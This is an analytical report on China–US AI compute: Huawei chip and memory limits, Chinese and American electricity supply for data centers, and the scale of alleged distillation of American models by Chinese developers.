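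Most of the increase comes between 2028 and 2030. Chinese HBM production would grow about 5.5-fold in that time, and the 980 would have three times as much compute per gigabyte as the 960. The product of these two factors accounts for the whole jump from one million H100e to between 12 and 18 million. The assumption about the chip therefore matters nearly as much as the one about memory, and there is less evidence for it.

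With 1.4 million wafers a month, the result falls to about 8–13 million H100e, or to about 6–8 million if the 980 also has no more compute per gigabyte than the 970. But Huawei could do better if it keeps getting foreign HBM or makes many more chips with slower memory, as it did in 2026.

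## Whether cheap electricity in China can make up for weaker chips

Huawei's chips use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same calculation, but China has plenty of electricity. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, concluded that this inefficiency is "relevant but not a limiting factor in China", which has "just Silicon Constraints". Others go further and argue that China can make up for weak chips by running more of them on cheap power, which works only if China has the additional chips.

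### The power China added in 2025

China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to official figures in The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). The China Electricity Council, an industry body, later put the total at 550 GW, almost 80% of it wind and solar, according to a machine translation of its report in Zhitongcaijing's *China Telecommunication Union* (2026).

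The table shows the new plants' estimated average output, assuming they run as much as existing plants of the same kind did in 2025.

| Type | Added in 2025 | Average output as a share of capacity | Average output of new plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 GW | 13% | 40 GW |
| Wind | 119 GW | 22% | 26 GW |
| Coal and gas | 93 GW | 49% | 46 GW |

That comes to about 110 GW, a fifth of the headline figure. The wind and solar shares are based on output figures in ChemNet's *Grid Integration and Operation of Renewable Energy in 2025*, and the coal and gas additions come from The Sun Daily's *China’s renewable energy boom sets new record in 2025* (2026).

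China's actual generation rose by only 488 terawatt-hours (TWh), an average of 56 GW. Many of the new plants ran for only part of the year, and some of their output replaced coal instead of adding to the total.

Construction has slowed since then. China added 160 GW of capacity in the first half of 2026, and the council expects about 400 GW for the whole year (Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026)). Yew and Wen report that the government's latest five-year plan adds 1,500 GW by 2030, or 300 GW a year. An energy official expects national demand to grow by about 600 TWh a year over the same period (Xinhua's *China's annual power consumption increase to reach around 600 bln kWh* (2026)). That would raise average demand by about 68 GW each year across all uses, including data centers and electric cars.

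### Spare plants and coal

David Fishman, who studies Chinese electricity, said in *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025) that China's reserve margin, the capacity a grid has beyond its highest demand, has never dropped below 80–100%. Regional American grids typically have a margin of about 15%. Fishman said that China treats data centers as a convenient way to "soak up oversupply".

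China had about 3,890 GW of generating capacity at the end of 2025, and demand that year peaked at 1,508 GW. Wind and solar plants may not be producing when people need them. Without them, capacity was about 2,050 GW, or 36% more than the peak. That is still a comfortable margin for the country as a whole, although the council expects supply to be tight in some regions in summer.

Coal is the main backup. The Standard's *Renewables push China's fossil-fuelled power into first annual drop in 10 years* reports that output from thermal plants, which mostly burn coal, fell 1% in 2025 to 6.29 trillion kilowatt-hours, an average of 718 GW. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026) puts thermal capacity at just over 1,500 GW, so these plants ran at about 48% of capacity. Running them at 55% would supply another 105 GW or so. Fishman said that relying on idle coal plants was "not preferable"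 but "doable".

### How much electricity data centers use

Chinese data centers use roughly 200 TWh a year, an average of 23 GW, based on a forecast by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that their use will nearly quadruple to 774 TWh by 2030, about 6% of national consumption (China Daily, *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030*, 2026). The current figure is uncertain because technology companies usually publish their total energy use without separating out data centers (Tang, *4 trends to better understand China’s data centers and their electricity demand*). An official category called internet data services used 49.4 TWh in the first half of 2026, 44% more than a year earlier, but it seems to cover only part of data center use.

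Other forecasts are lower. Pei Shanpeng of the State Power Investment Corporation, a large Chinese power company, expects data centers' electricity use to rise by 300–500 TWh between 2026 and 2030, according to AsiaOne's *China's push for green power use in AI projects faces hurdles* (2026). China Daily's *China's strong power capacity fuels AI boom* (2026) cites a Beijing Institute of Technology projection that data centers will use 526 TWh in 2030, or 4.8% of national use. That share implies national use of about 11,000 TWh in 2030, but China should reach that total this year, so the projection may rest on old data.

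Wood Mackenzie's forecast looks high. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centers worldwide will use 465 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025. Wood Mackenzie expects an increase of more than 570 TWh in China alone.

Even so, the forecasts imply an average of only 60 to 88 GW in 2030, and much of that will power ordinary servers. The bank Macquarie estimates that China's AI-related power demand through 2030 will equal 1–5% of the power the country added over the previous five years, compared with 50–70% for the United States. Ma cites the estimate in *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*.

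### Moving data centers west

China's best wind and solar sites are far from its largest cities. The northern regions got 79% of the wind capacity added in 2025. The Eastern Data, Western Computing program, which steers data centers toward that power, is built around eight national computing hubs. Wood Mackenzie expects the hubs to hold over 70% of the country's computing capacity through 2060.

Price is the main attraction for companies. Industrial electricity in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia costs about 30% less than on the coast, according to an article by Weijin Research that Ma translated. Data centers that use Chinese chips in the national hubs also get subsidies, which bring the price below 0.4 yuan (5.6 cents) per kilowatt-hour. American industry pays about 9.1 cents on average.

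Distance from users doesn't matter for training and hardly matters for chatbots, because light takes only about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometers through optical fiber and back, while a chatbot's user waits several seconds for an answer. It does matter for services such as high-frequency trading, which will stay in the east. The government can also send western power to data centers in the east. Lines from west to east can carry 340 GW, according to China Services Info's *China records historic green power shift*.

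The timing of the power supply is harder to match, because the surplus comes on sunny afternoons and windy nights, while data centers run around the clock. In 2025 Chinese grids used 94% of the available wind power and 95% of the available solar power. Grid operators curtailed the rest, meaning they told plants to produce less than they could. By these percentages, the lost output was about 134 TWh, two thirds of what all Chinese data centers use.

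Wood Mackenzie says that batteries and better scheduling are turning data centers into flexible users of power. But Pei told an industry conference in June that, for now at least, operators "cannot really adjust" their consumption much, because chips are so expensive that owners want to use them as intensively as possible. This makes the government's renewable energy goal ambitious. It wants renewables to supply 80% of data centers' electricity by 2030, up from 11% in 2023. Grid companies may also resist direct lines between wind farms and data centers, since they would lose sales.

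AsiaOne reports that rapid construction has already strained the power system in some areas by raising both average and peak demand. Wood Mackenzie expects a lack of local grid capacity to push some new data centers out of the hubs. A researcher at a State Grid institute said that making 15% of the load adjustable would significantly reduce the need for grid expansion over the next three to five years.

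Connection times are poorly documented. Rui Ma, who founded the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI hubs in 2025 and wrote that "people treated energy availability as a given". Her account suggests short waits, but it is one visitor's impression, and she told Fortune that she isn't an energy expert. The local shortages suggest that waits vary by region.

Some data centers also have power but too little suitable work. Corvino's rough figure is that only about 20% of Chinese AI chips are in use at any moment. Weak chips scattered among many small sites would be hard to use for a large training run, no matter how cheap their electricity was.

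### Electricity per calculation

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* compares Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Huawei's system is 1.7 times as fast on 16-bit numbers but draws 559 kilowatts against Nvidia's 145. Dividing power by speed gives the energy per operation, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule):

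CloudMatrix 384: 559 kW ÷ 300 petaFLOPS ≈ 1.87 picojoules

GB200 NVL72: 145 kW ÷ 180 petaFLOPS ≈ 0.81 picojoules

Huawei's system therefore uses about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation. The comparison comes from the SemiAnalysis study by Patel and colleagues, which gives a ratio of 2.5 in its text. Both ratios use the systems' rated speeds, so the real gap is wider if Huawei's chips spend more time waiting for data than the other system's do.

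The gap is also wider with 8-bit numbers. Blackwell chips run twice as fast with them, while the Ascend 910C doesn't support them directly. The newer Ascend 950DT does, and Huawei specifies a 100-kilowatt supply for a cabinet of 64 of these chips, or about 1.56 kilowatts each. At one petaFLOPS per chip, that is 1.56 picojoules per 8-bit operation, nearly four times Blackwell's 0.4. The cabinet may draw less than its full supply, but this estimate leaves out the power used by the network between cabinets.

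Nvidia claims that Blackwell's successor, Rubin, delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. Nvidia chose the comparison, but even half that improvement would leave Huawei much further behind.

Cheap electricity makes up for only part of this difference. At Weijin's prices, an operation on the CloudMatrix costs 2.3 × 5.6 ÷ 9.1, or about 1.4 times as much in electricity as one on the GB200 in America. In the 8-bit comparison, it costs about 2.4 times as much. Many Chinese companies may not get the subsidized price. Weijin puts the yearly electricity bill for a mainstream cloud company's one-gigawatt data center at 8–9 billion yuan, or about 1 yuan per kilowatt-hour.

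Electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. An Ascend 950DT running all year, with 30% added for cooling and other losses, uses about $1,000 of electricity at China's subsidized price. The chip probably costs around $20,000. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar of chip price as the 950DT. A Chinese developer using weaker chips can afford the extra electricity more easily than the extra chips, which it may not be able to get.

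### The power needed for a year's worth of Ascends

Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, described earlier, is 430,000 Ascend 910Cs and 1.07 million chips from the 950 series. Assuming that both versions of the 950 draw the same power, the calculation is:

1. 430,000 × 1.46 kilowatts ≈ 0.6 GW for the 910Cs.
2. 1.07 million × 1.56 kilowatts ≈ 1.7 GW for the 950s.
3. Adding 30% for cooling and other losses brings the total to about 3 GW.

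Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt powers 270,000 to 480,000 H100 equivalents at the Huawei campus in Horinger, which gives a similar result of 1.8 to 3.3 GW.

All of these chips would need three gigawatts, which is about 0.5% of the capacity China added in 2025 and 5% of that year's increase in average generation. Chinese grids curtailed an average of 15 GW of wind and solar power, five times what the chips would need.

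Importing chips wouldn't change this much. The three million H200s that McGuire considered would need about 6 GW at 2 kilowatts each.

China can easily afford the extra electricity that inefficient chips use, but cheap power doesn't help Huawei make more chips. Memory limits Huawei's output, so it would still be making 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 even if China had built twice as many power plants in 2025.

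The calculation also casts doubt on the highest forecasts of data-center demand. Wood Mackenzie's forecast implies that average consumption will rise by about 65 GW by 2030, or more than 13 GW a year. Ordinary servers and other companies' chips will account for some of that, but Huawei's output would still have to grow several times.

### Old chips and power-hungry networks

The best argument that plentiful power helps China make up for weaker chips is that its companies can keep running old chips that an American company short of power might replace. Old chips are hard to combine with new ones in a single training run, but they can run models for users, which frees the better chips for training.

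The benefit of keeping old chips running depends on how quickly the supply of new chips grows. Suppose two companies buy the same amount of computing power each year, but one keeps its chips for six years and the other for four. If their purchases stay constant, the first company has 50% more computing power in total. If purchases grow by 50% a year, it has 14% more, and if they double every year, only 5% more, because the old chips are a small part of the total. Plentiful electricity is therefore most useful when export controls are working well and few new chips arrive.

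Extra electricity can also power a better network. The CloudMatrix 384 gives its chips fast connections using 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Patel and colleagues note that Nvidia announced a similar 256-chip system in 2022 but never brought it to production because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei has more reason to accept those drawbacks, since its individual chips are weaker. The network trades electricity for performance and probably raises utilisation, though it isn't clear by how much.

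A reader of Ma's article argued that China can put up with using more electricity while its chips improve, because new chip designs take two or three years and American transmission lines take ten to fifteen. This assumes that Chinese chips will catch up, but Epoch AI expects them to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

### When electricity would begin to matter in China

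Power would probably become a problem at individual sites first. To match the 1.2 million H100e of Colossus 2, the largest American data center, a site with Huawei chips would need 2.5 to 4.4 GW at Horinger's efficiency. A typical ultra-high-voltage line in China can carry about 8 GW, so one line could supply the site, but this would use a third to a half of its capacity. The developer would have to arrange the power years ahead, and some of the hubs are already short of grid capacity.

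Chip production would have to grow roughly tenfold before electricity became a constraint for China as a whole. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year. At Horinger's efficiency, those chips would need 25 to 67 GW, while officials expect total power demand to grow by 68 GW a year. More efficient chips would need less, but AI would still be competing with factories and electric cars for new power. China could run its coal plants harder, but that would make its 80% renewable target for data centers difficult to meet.

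## Whether electricity really limits American developers

Power shortages delay many American data centers, but it is much less clear that they limit the largest American training runs. People who worry about the American grid think the United States has the opposite problem from China, which has spare electricity but too few chips. But American developers can afford very expensive electricity, and American companies are short of chips too.

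### Waiting for the grid

Building a large American data center takes about two years, while a new high-voltage line takes five to ten, according to an AFP article in Dawn. Before connecting a large data center, a grid operator has to study whether supply and demand will stay balanced, and may then need to build new lines or substations. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* reported waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia.

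New power plants also have to wait, and their median wait rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023 (Gillett, 2026). In *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, Gillett argues that America has enough electricity for its data centers but can't get it to where they are.

The queue is longer than real demand warrants. TBPN Digest's *The AI Power Crisis* (2026), a summary of an interview with a SemiAnalysis analyst, describes about a terawatt of connection requests, many of them speculative. Each developer has a reason to file early in case its competitors do, and the extra requests slow the queue for everyone.

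Equipment is also scarce. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from the New York University research institute DRI, reports that transformers now take four or five years to arrive, up from 24 to 30 months. It also reports that the utility AEP Ohio paused all new data center connections, and that nearly half of the 12 GW of data center capacity planned for 2026 faces delays or cancellation.

The grid operator PJM holds auctions to pay power plants in advance to be available in a given year. For 2026–27 it paid $329 per megawatt per day, more than nine times the price two years earlier. At the next auction, in December 2025, the price hit its cap and PJM still got about 6.6 GW less capacity than it wanted. The shortfall leaves its region with thinner reserves on the hottest and coldest days, but no customers are disconnected because of it.

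Data centers only partly explain why electricity costs more in the PJM region. Wholesale prices there rose 76% in the year to early 2026, and Ostrovsky reports that an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Some observers blame PJM's demand forecasts instead. Texas also has many new data centers, but it relies less on forecasts, and its prices rose much less.

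Local governments can block a project even if it has money and power. Fortune (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley considers these local decisions the real constraint, because federal policy can't reach them. According to the newsletter *The Real AI Bottleneck*, opponents have blocked or delayed over $60 billion worth of projects. At Epoch AI's figure of $29 billion per gigawatt, that is about 2 GW, or more if the $60 billion excludes chips. Some places have adopted moratoria on new data centers, and lawsuits are challenging these moratoria as unconstitutional, according to a Heatmap headline in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*

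One of the best-known delays is at Project Jupiter, a large data center planned in New Mexico. In September 2026 Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which invokes a contract clause for events outside a company's control. Oracle cited delays in securing power, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* reports that Oracle is not leaving the project but wants protection from paying rent if the site misses its planned 2028 opening. The notice is good evidence that the project may be delayed, but not that Oracle will end up with less capacity.

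OpenAI ran into a similar problem at Abilene. Oracle's Larry Ellison said the site could grow to 20 buildings, but the Texas grid operator could supply enough power for only eight for the time being, The Information reported. OpenAI looked for sites in other states. By April 2026 only 0.3 GW was running at Abilene, but six more American Stargate sites were under construction, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

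### What Morgan Stanley's forecasts measure

Morgan Stanley publishes the most widely quoted shortage forecasts. The bank estimates how much power new American data centers will need, then subtracts what projects already underway and spare grid capacity can provide.

| Forecast | Period | Power needed | Power available | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2025–28 | 69 GW | 25 GW | 44 GW |
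| December 2025 | 2025–28 | — | — | 47 GW |
| Bank's website, undated | to 2028 | 74 GW | 25 GW, implied | 49 GW |
| Mid-2026 | 2026–28 | 68 GW | 30 GW | 38 GW |

The November 2025 breakdown comes from Aigazine. A few weeks later, Morgan Stanley raised its forecast because it expected Nvidia to sell more chips, according to *Morgan Stanley names key winners amid growing AI power gap* (2025). The 49 GW figure is from the bank's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck*, and the 2026 figures are from The Motley Fool (2026). The latest shortfall is smaller partly because the bank counts more available power and partly because the forecast no longer includes 2025.

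These shortfalls don't count the power developers could get by working around the grid. In November 2025 the bank thought such workarounds could reduce the deficit to about 13 GW, according to *Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power*. *Can the grid deliver the watts the chips have already ordered?* (Waggs, 2026), from an anonymous newsletter, cites a June 2026 workbook for the bank's clients that puts the deficit at about 11 GW after counting gas turbines, fuel cells, sites at nuclear plants and converted bitcoin mines. The shortage after workarounds has therefore barely changed, and is less than a third of the headline figure.

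The 11 GW deficit is also less alarming when expressed as a delay. If American data centers need 68 GW over three years, or about 23 GW a year, the deficit puts them about six months behind.

Morgan Stanley estimates power demand from the chips that Nvidia expects to deliver. It therefore assumes that Nvidia can make those chips, and that buyers will still want them in America even if there isn't enough power to run them. If a memory shortage slowed Nvidia down, the power shortage would be smaller.

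Other forecasts have risen quickly. TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) describes a forecast of 194 GW by 2035, 83% higher than the same research firm had predicted seven months earlier. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centers will use 9–17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4–5% now. The range is wide largely because nobody knows how many planned data centers companies will build. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* describes an announcement as "a claim on power", land, equipment and political permission, rather than as consumption.

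The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, forecasts slower growth. It projects that the world's data centers will use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025, which would raise their average power draw by 59 GW. Morgan Stanley expects a larger increase in America alone by 2028. The two measures differ because data centers don't always run at full capacity, but that can't explain the whole gap. According to Asianet Newsable's report on the outlook, the agency also warns that planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can support, and that companies won't build all of them.

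### Why developers can pay for power

In December 2025, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI published *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* They argued that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think". Ostrovsky made much the same case for Epoch AI in July 2026:

1. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI chips.
2. Companies that can pay for the chips can therefore pay much more than usual for electricity.
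3. That money can buy power without a long wait for the grid, from gas turbines or from solar panels with batteries. Data centers can also get connected sooner if they agree to use less power when the grid is strained.
4. Supply will therefore probably grow with demand.

By the figures used earlier, building and equipping a gigawatt data center costs $5.8 billion a year when spread over five years, and powering it costs $530 million a year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total annual cost by only 8%.

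Waiting can cost far more. If a finished data center sits idle for a year, its owner loses a fifth of those five years, or $5.8 billion. The extra electricity price that would cost the owner the same amount is:

$5.8 billion ÷ (5 years × 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year) ≈ 13 cents per kilowatt-hour

The owner could therefore pay 19 cents instead of 6 for all five years and be no worse off than if it had waited a year for cheap power. This assumes the company has already bought its chips. A company that expected the delay could order them later, and would lose time but not the value of idle chips.

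Even PJM's high auction price adds only about $120 million a year to the cost of a gigawatt data center, or 2% of the yearly cost of the buildings and equipment. Households can't absorb higher prices as easily, which helps explain the local opposition.

Developers can't quickly buy more large gas turbines, though, because manufacturers have sold most of what they can make until about 2029 or 2030. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that buyers could pay manufacturers to expand. Power generation is only about 7% of a data center's cost, so developers could pay $200 billion instead of $100 billion for 100 GW. The extra $100 billion would equal 20 years of the turbine makers' current capital spending. This argument seems right for the long run, but manufacturers need years to expand, and they have to believe orders will continue.

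### Gas, solar and flexible demand

In the meantime, developers are buying smaller gas generators. According to TBPN Digest, SemiAnalysis counted at least 12 manufacturers with orders of more than 400 megawatts for American data centers. If each has that much, the orders total at least 4.8 gigawatts.

xAI brought its 140-megawatt site online so quickly by using gas turbines, which reportedly lacked pollution controls. Ostrovsky notes that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, spiked in nearby parts of Memphis. Other towns that hear about this may be less willing to accept on-site gas.

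Solar power avoids the pollution and the wait for turbines, but a data center needs electricity at night too. If solar panels produce 20% of their capacity on average, a one-gigawatt data center needs 5 GW of panels and around 18 gigawatt-hours of batteries. At assumed prices of $1 per watt for installed panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, they would cost:

$5 billion + $3.6 billion = $8.6 billion

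That adds about 30% to the cost of the data center. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $430 million a year before interest, less than the $530 million grid bill. But a few cloudy days would drain the batteries, so the site would still need a backup. The panels would also cover at least 100 square kilometers. Solar is growing fast in America despite subsidy cuts and tariffs, and Apricitas' *America's Electricity Gap* forecasts that it will meet most of the country's growth in electricity demand.

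Flexible demand may be cheaper still. Utilities build the grid for a few hours of very high demand each year, and much of it is idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the grid would have room for another 76 GW if data centers used less power during those peak hours, enough to reduce their yearly consumption by 0.25%. That is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. A 100-day training run would lose six hours on average, although the loss would depend on the weather.

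Ostrovsky concedes that this is harder than it sounds, since otherwise data centers would already be doing it. Users might notice slower AI services on a very hot day, though Hyperdimensional argues that the benefits easily justify the slowdown. Flexibility also doesn't help much where the local power line is too small for the data center.

### New chips compared with new data centers

A rough test of the power shortage is to compare the electricity that new chips need with the data center capacity that opens. Epoch AI's figures make it possible to estimate the first number:

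1. All the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW if they ran at full power. Epoch AI gets this by multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover the rest of the data center.
2. The world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, and chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. The power they need therefore grows about 1.9-fold a year (2.6 ÷ 1.4).
3. On that trend, new chips needed about 14 GW in 2025 and need 26 GW in 2026.
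4. At America's 72% share of the world's AI compute, its new chips would need about 10 GW in 2025 and 19 GW in 2026.

Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026 gives a similar result. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts and the same multiplier applies, they would need about 21 GW worldwide, not counting chips from Google, Amazon and others.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power for new AI chips in America | 10 GW | 19 GW |
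| New American data center capacity | about 13 GW | 6–12 GW |

The 13 GW comes from S&P Global, which found that grid power supplied to American data centers rose 25% in 2025, to 64.4 GW. That figure includes cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centers, but not on-site generation. The high end of the 2026 range is the 12 GW that NYU DRI reports companies had planned, and the low end is half of that. Goldman Sachs's forecast is within the range, with demand from American data centers rising by 10 GW in 2026.

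On these numbers, America had roughly enough new capacity for its chips in 2025 but not in 2026. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because chips rarely draw their full rated power, companies retire old chips, and some chips sold late in the year won't be switched on until the next. With the lower multiplier of 2 used earlier, the chips would need about 15 GW instead of 19.

Goldman Sachs also expects demand to rise by another 25 GW in 2027. If data centers open quickly enough to allow that, many of the chips left waiting in 2026 will get power a year late.

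Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that a company without enough sites near power could have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", according to Energy Daily. This is better evidence for the Watt's Law argument than the size of a supercomputer's electricity bill, but Nadella didn't say how many chips were idle.

### American companies are short of chips too

American developers can't get all the chips they want, though people who argue that electricity is the limit usually assume they can. They can legally buy the best chips, but so can many other companies, and there aren't enough. By late 2025, SK Hynix had sold all of its high-bandwidth memory through 2026, according to Cobazpost (2025). Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026 and that its customers still wanted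 more.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, even though capacity was growing three- to fourfold a year. An American developer that wants more chips generally has to wait or outbid another buyer.

American developers seem to be short of more than just electricity or just chips. If only electricity were short, unused chips would pile up and buyers would cancel orders, and if only chips were short, data centers with power would stand empty. Neither seems to be happening on a large scale. Memory is sold out, and the six largest American cloud companies have signed more than $1.2 trillion of data center leases, according to Fortune. The International Energy Agency lists grid connections, power equipment, memory and chip packaging as limits on growth.

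More American power would therefore help less than Morgan Stanley's shortfall suggests. It wouldn't increase the output of TSMC or SK Hynix in the short run. Some of the chips for the new data centers would have to come from other countries' orders, so America's share of the world's compute would grow more than the total.

### Delays now and a possible ceiling later

Most of this evidence suggests that American developers will get the power they want later than planned, not that a lack of electricity will permanently stop their growth.

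Delays still matter because the power demand of the largest training runs has grown about 2.2-fold a year, according to research by Epoch AI and EPRI summarized in fullmetalresearcher's *The real bottleneck*. If every new site were six months late, the largest run at any given time would use about a third less power. That would be a real loss for the developer, but six months is much shorter than the roughly two years by which the largest Chinese site trails the largest American ones.

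The case that electricity will limit American developers is stronger for the 2030s. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) starts from a projection that American AI data centers will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030. If they kept growing at that rate, they would need 500 GW by 2035, more than all American electricity users buy now. America would have to add 90 GW a year for AI alone in the early 2030s, compared with the 51 GW it added for all purposes in 2024. Horton, who worked on energy policy for the British government, thinks AI companies need to invest much more in energy infrastructure now.

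Horton's starting figure of 5 GW looks too low, which makes the problem more urgent. If 72% of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were in America, they would need about 22 GW at full power. But money or chips may limit growth at this rate before electricity does. Spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI notes that a further acceleration in chip production would require dramatic economic changes.

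### The needs of one training run

A national power shortage also doesn't have to limit the largest training run. The Epoch AI and EPRI research implies that run will need about 4 GW by 2030, while Ostrovsky suggests it could need 10 GW. If the current trend continues, all American AI data centers together could need 100 GW by then, so the largest run would use between 4% and 10% of the total.

The leading developers also use only a minority of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, so they can grow faster than the industry by outbidding other companies for chips and sites with power. Epoch AI expects that advantage to fade within a few years as their share of compute increases.

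So far, the largest sites have kept up with the power needs of training. The power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, slightly faster than the power needed for training has grown. Developers can also choose where to build. Goldman Sachs expects serious strain on the grid in the Mid-Atlantic, Mid-Continent and Northwest, but relatively little in Texas and Georgia.

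In an October 2025 report for Epoch AI, Sevilla and Troynikov showed how a developer could divide a 10 GW training run among a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. They expect developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before resorting to this.

A power shortage would probably affect service to users first, because serving them takes many more sites than training does and customers notice when it slows down. Developers might then move chips from training to serving, as Alibaba's Lin said Chinese companies already do. That would shrink the largest training runs even though the sites hosting them had enough electricity.

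## How much Chinese models owe to distillation and imitation

Chinese developers have probably saved months of work by training their models on answers from American models. American companies and agencies have accused eight Chinese companies of doing this without permission. But even the largest amount they allege equals only a few percent of the data in a pre-training set, and some Chinese developers have meanwhile greatly increased their own pre-training.

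Distillation matters to the argument about chips because a developer in Beijing that trains on Claude's answers benefits from computation that Anthropic paid for.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a weaker model (the student) learns to imitate a stronger one (the teacher):

1. The developer collects tasks, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the teacher's written reasoning if it can get it.
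3. It filters the results, throwing out wrong or badly written ones. A program can check most mathematics and code, and another model can grade the rest.
4. It trains the student to predict the saved text, one token at a time.

Developers often do this with their own models, to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about using a competitor's model without permission.

The main alternative to distillation is reinforcement learning, where the model has to find good answers by itself. Suppose a student model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and a teacher model solves it half the time. The developer then needs about 1,000 attempts to get a correct solution from the student, but only two from the teacher. A student that never solves the problem has nothing to reinforce, but it can still imitate the teacher's solution. A solution also provides more information than a score,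 which only shows whether thousands of tokens of work ended in the right answer.

DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning in its 2025 paper on R1. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned another on about 800,000 examples produced largely with R1. On a difficult mathematics competition, the distilled model scored 72.6%, compared with 47% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. The distilled model was cheap to train only because DeepSeek had already paid to train R1.

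Distillation can't replace pre-training in the same way. A student model can't use a worked solution until it has learned a good deal about language, code and the world from trillions of tokens of text. A teacher model could in theory generate all of that text, but at the $15 per million tokens that Moonshot charges for K3's output, the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used for V4-Pro would cost about $500 million. The text would also leave out anything the teacher had learned but wasn't prompted to write about.

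### Fast-following

A developer can also save compute by fast-following, which means copying published methods and working only on ideas that others have shown to be promising. This doesn't require access to anyone's model. OpenAI kept the details of o1 secret, but the model's success showed competitors that training on long chains of reasoning was worth the money. DeepSeek released R1 a few months later.

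Fast-following could save more compute than distillation. If the final run takes a fifth of a developer's research compute, experiments and other work take four times as much as the run. A follower that could skip half of that work would save twice the compute of its final run. The half is only an illustration, since nobody outside these companies knows how many experiments they avoid. Blocking accounts doesn't stop fast-following, and American developers also fast-follow, as they did with DeepSeek's GRPO.

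### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025 and, according to Just Security, took its accusation against DeepSeek to a House committee. Anthropic published the most detailed figures in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which accused three companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies allegedly targeted mostly Claude's reasoning, coding and use of software tools. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, producing scores it could use for reinforcement learning, and rewrite politically sensitive questions into forms acceptable to Chinese censors.

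In a letter to senators and White House officials, Anthropic then accused Alibaba of distilling Claude through nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*). By September, Anthropic (2026) had raised the figure to 151 million between May and July. Traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so July can account for at most 93 million. That leaves at least 58 million for May and June, about twice the letter's total, so Anthropic must have counted many exchanges that the letter missed or that came after it.

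The table compares the September figures with the 33 trillion tokens in V4-Pro's training set, assuming that each exchange gives a developer 5,000 tokens of usable text. Anthropic has not published the actual number.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged | Tokens at 5,000 each | Share of 33 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | 151 million | 755 billion | 2.3% |
| Moonshot | May–July | 23 million | 115 billion | 0.35% |
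| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 61 billion | 0.18% |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 17 billion | 0.05% |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 0.4 million | 2 billion | 0.006% |

The periods differ too much for a simple ranking. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's and about half of Alibaba's.

An exchange also isn't necessarily a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, then kept some of the answers for training. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure, which is closer to engineering help than to distillation.

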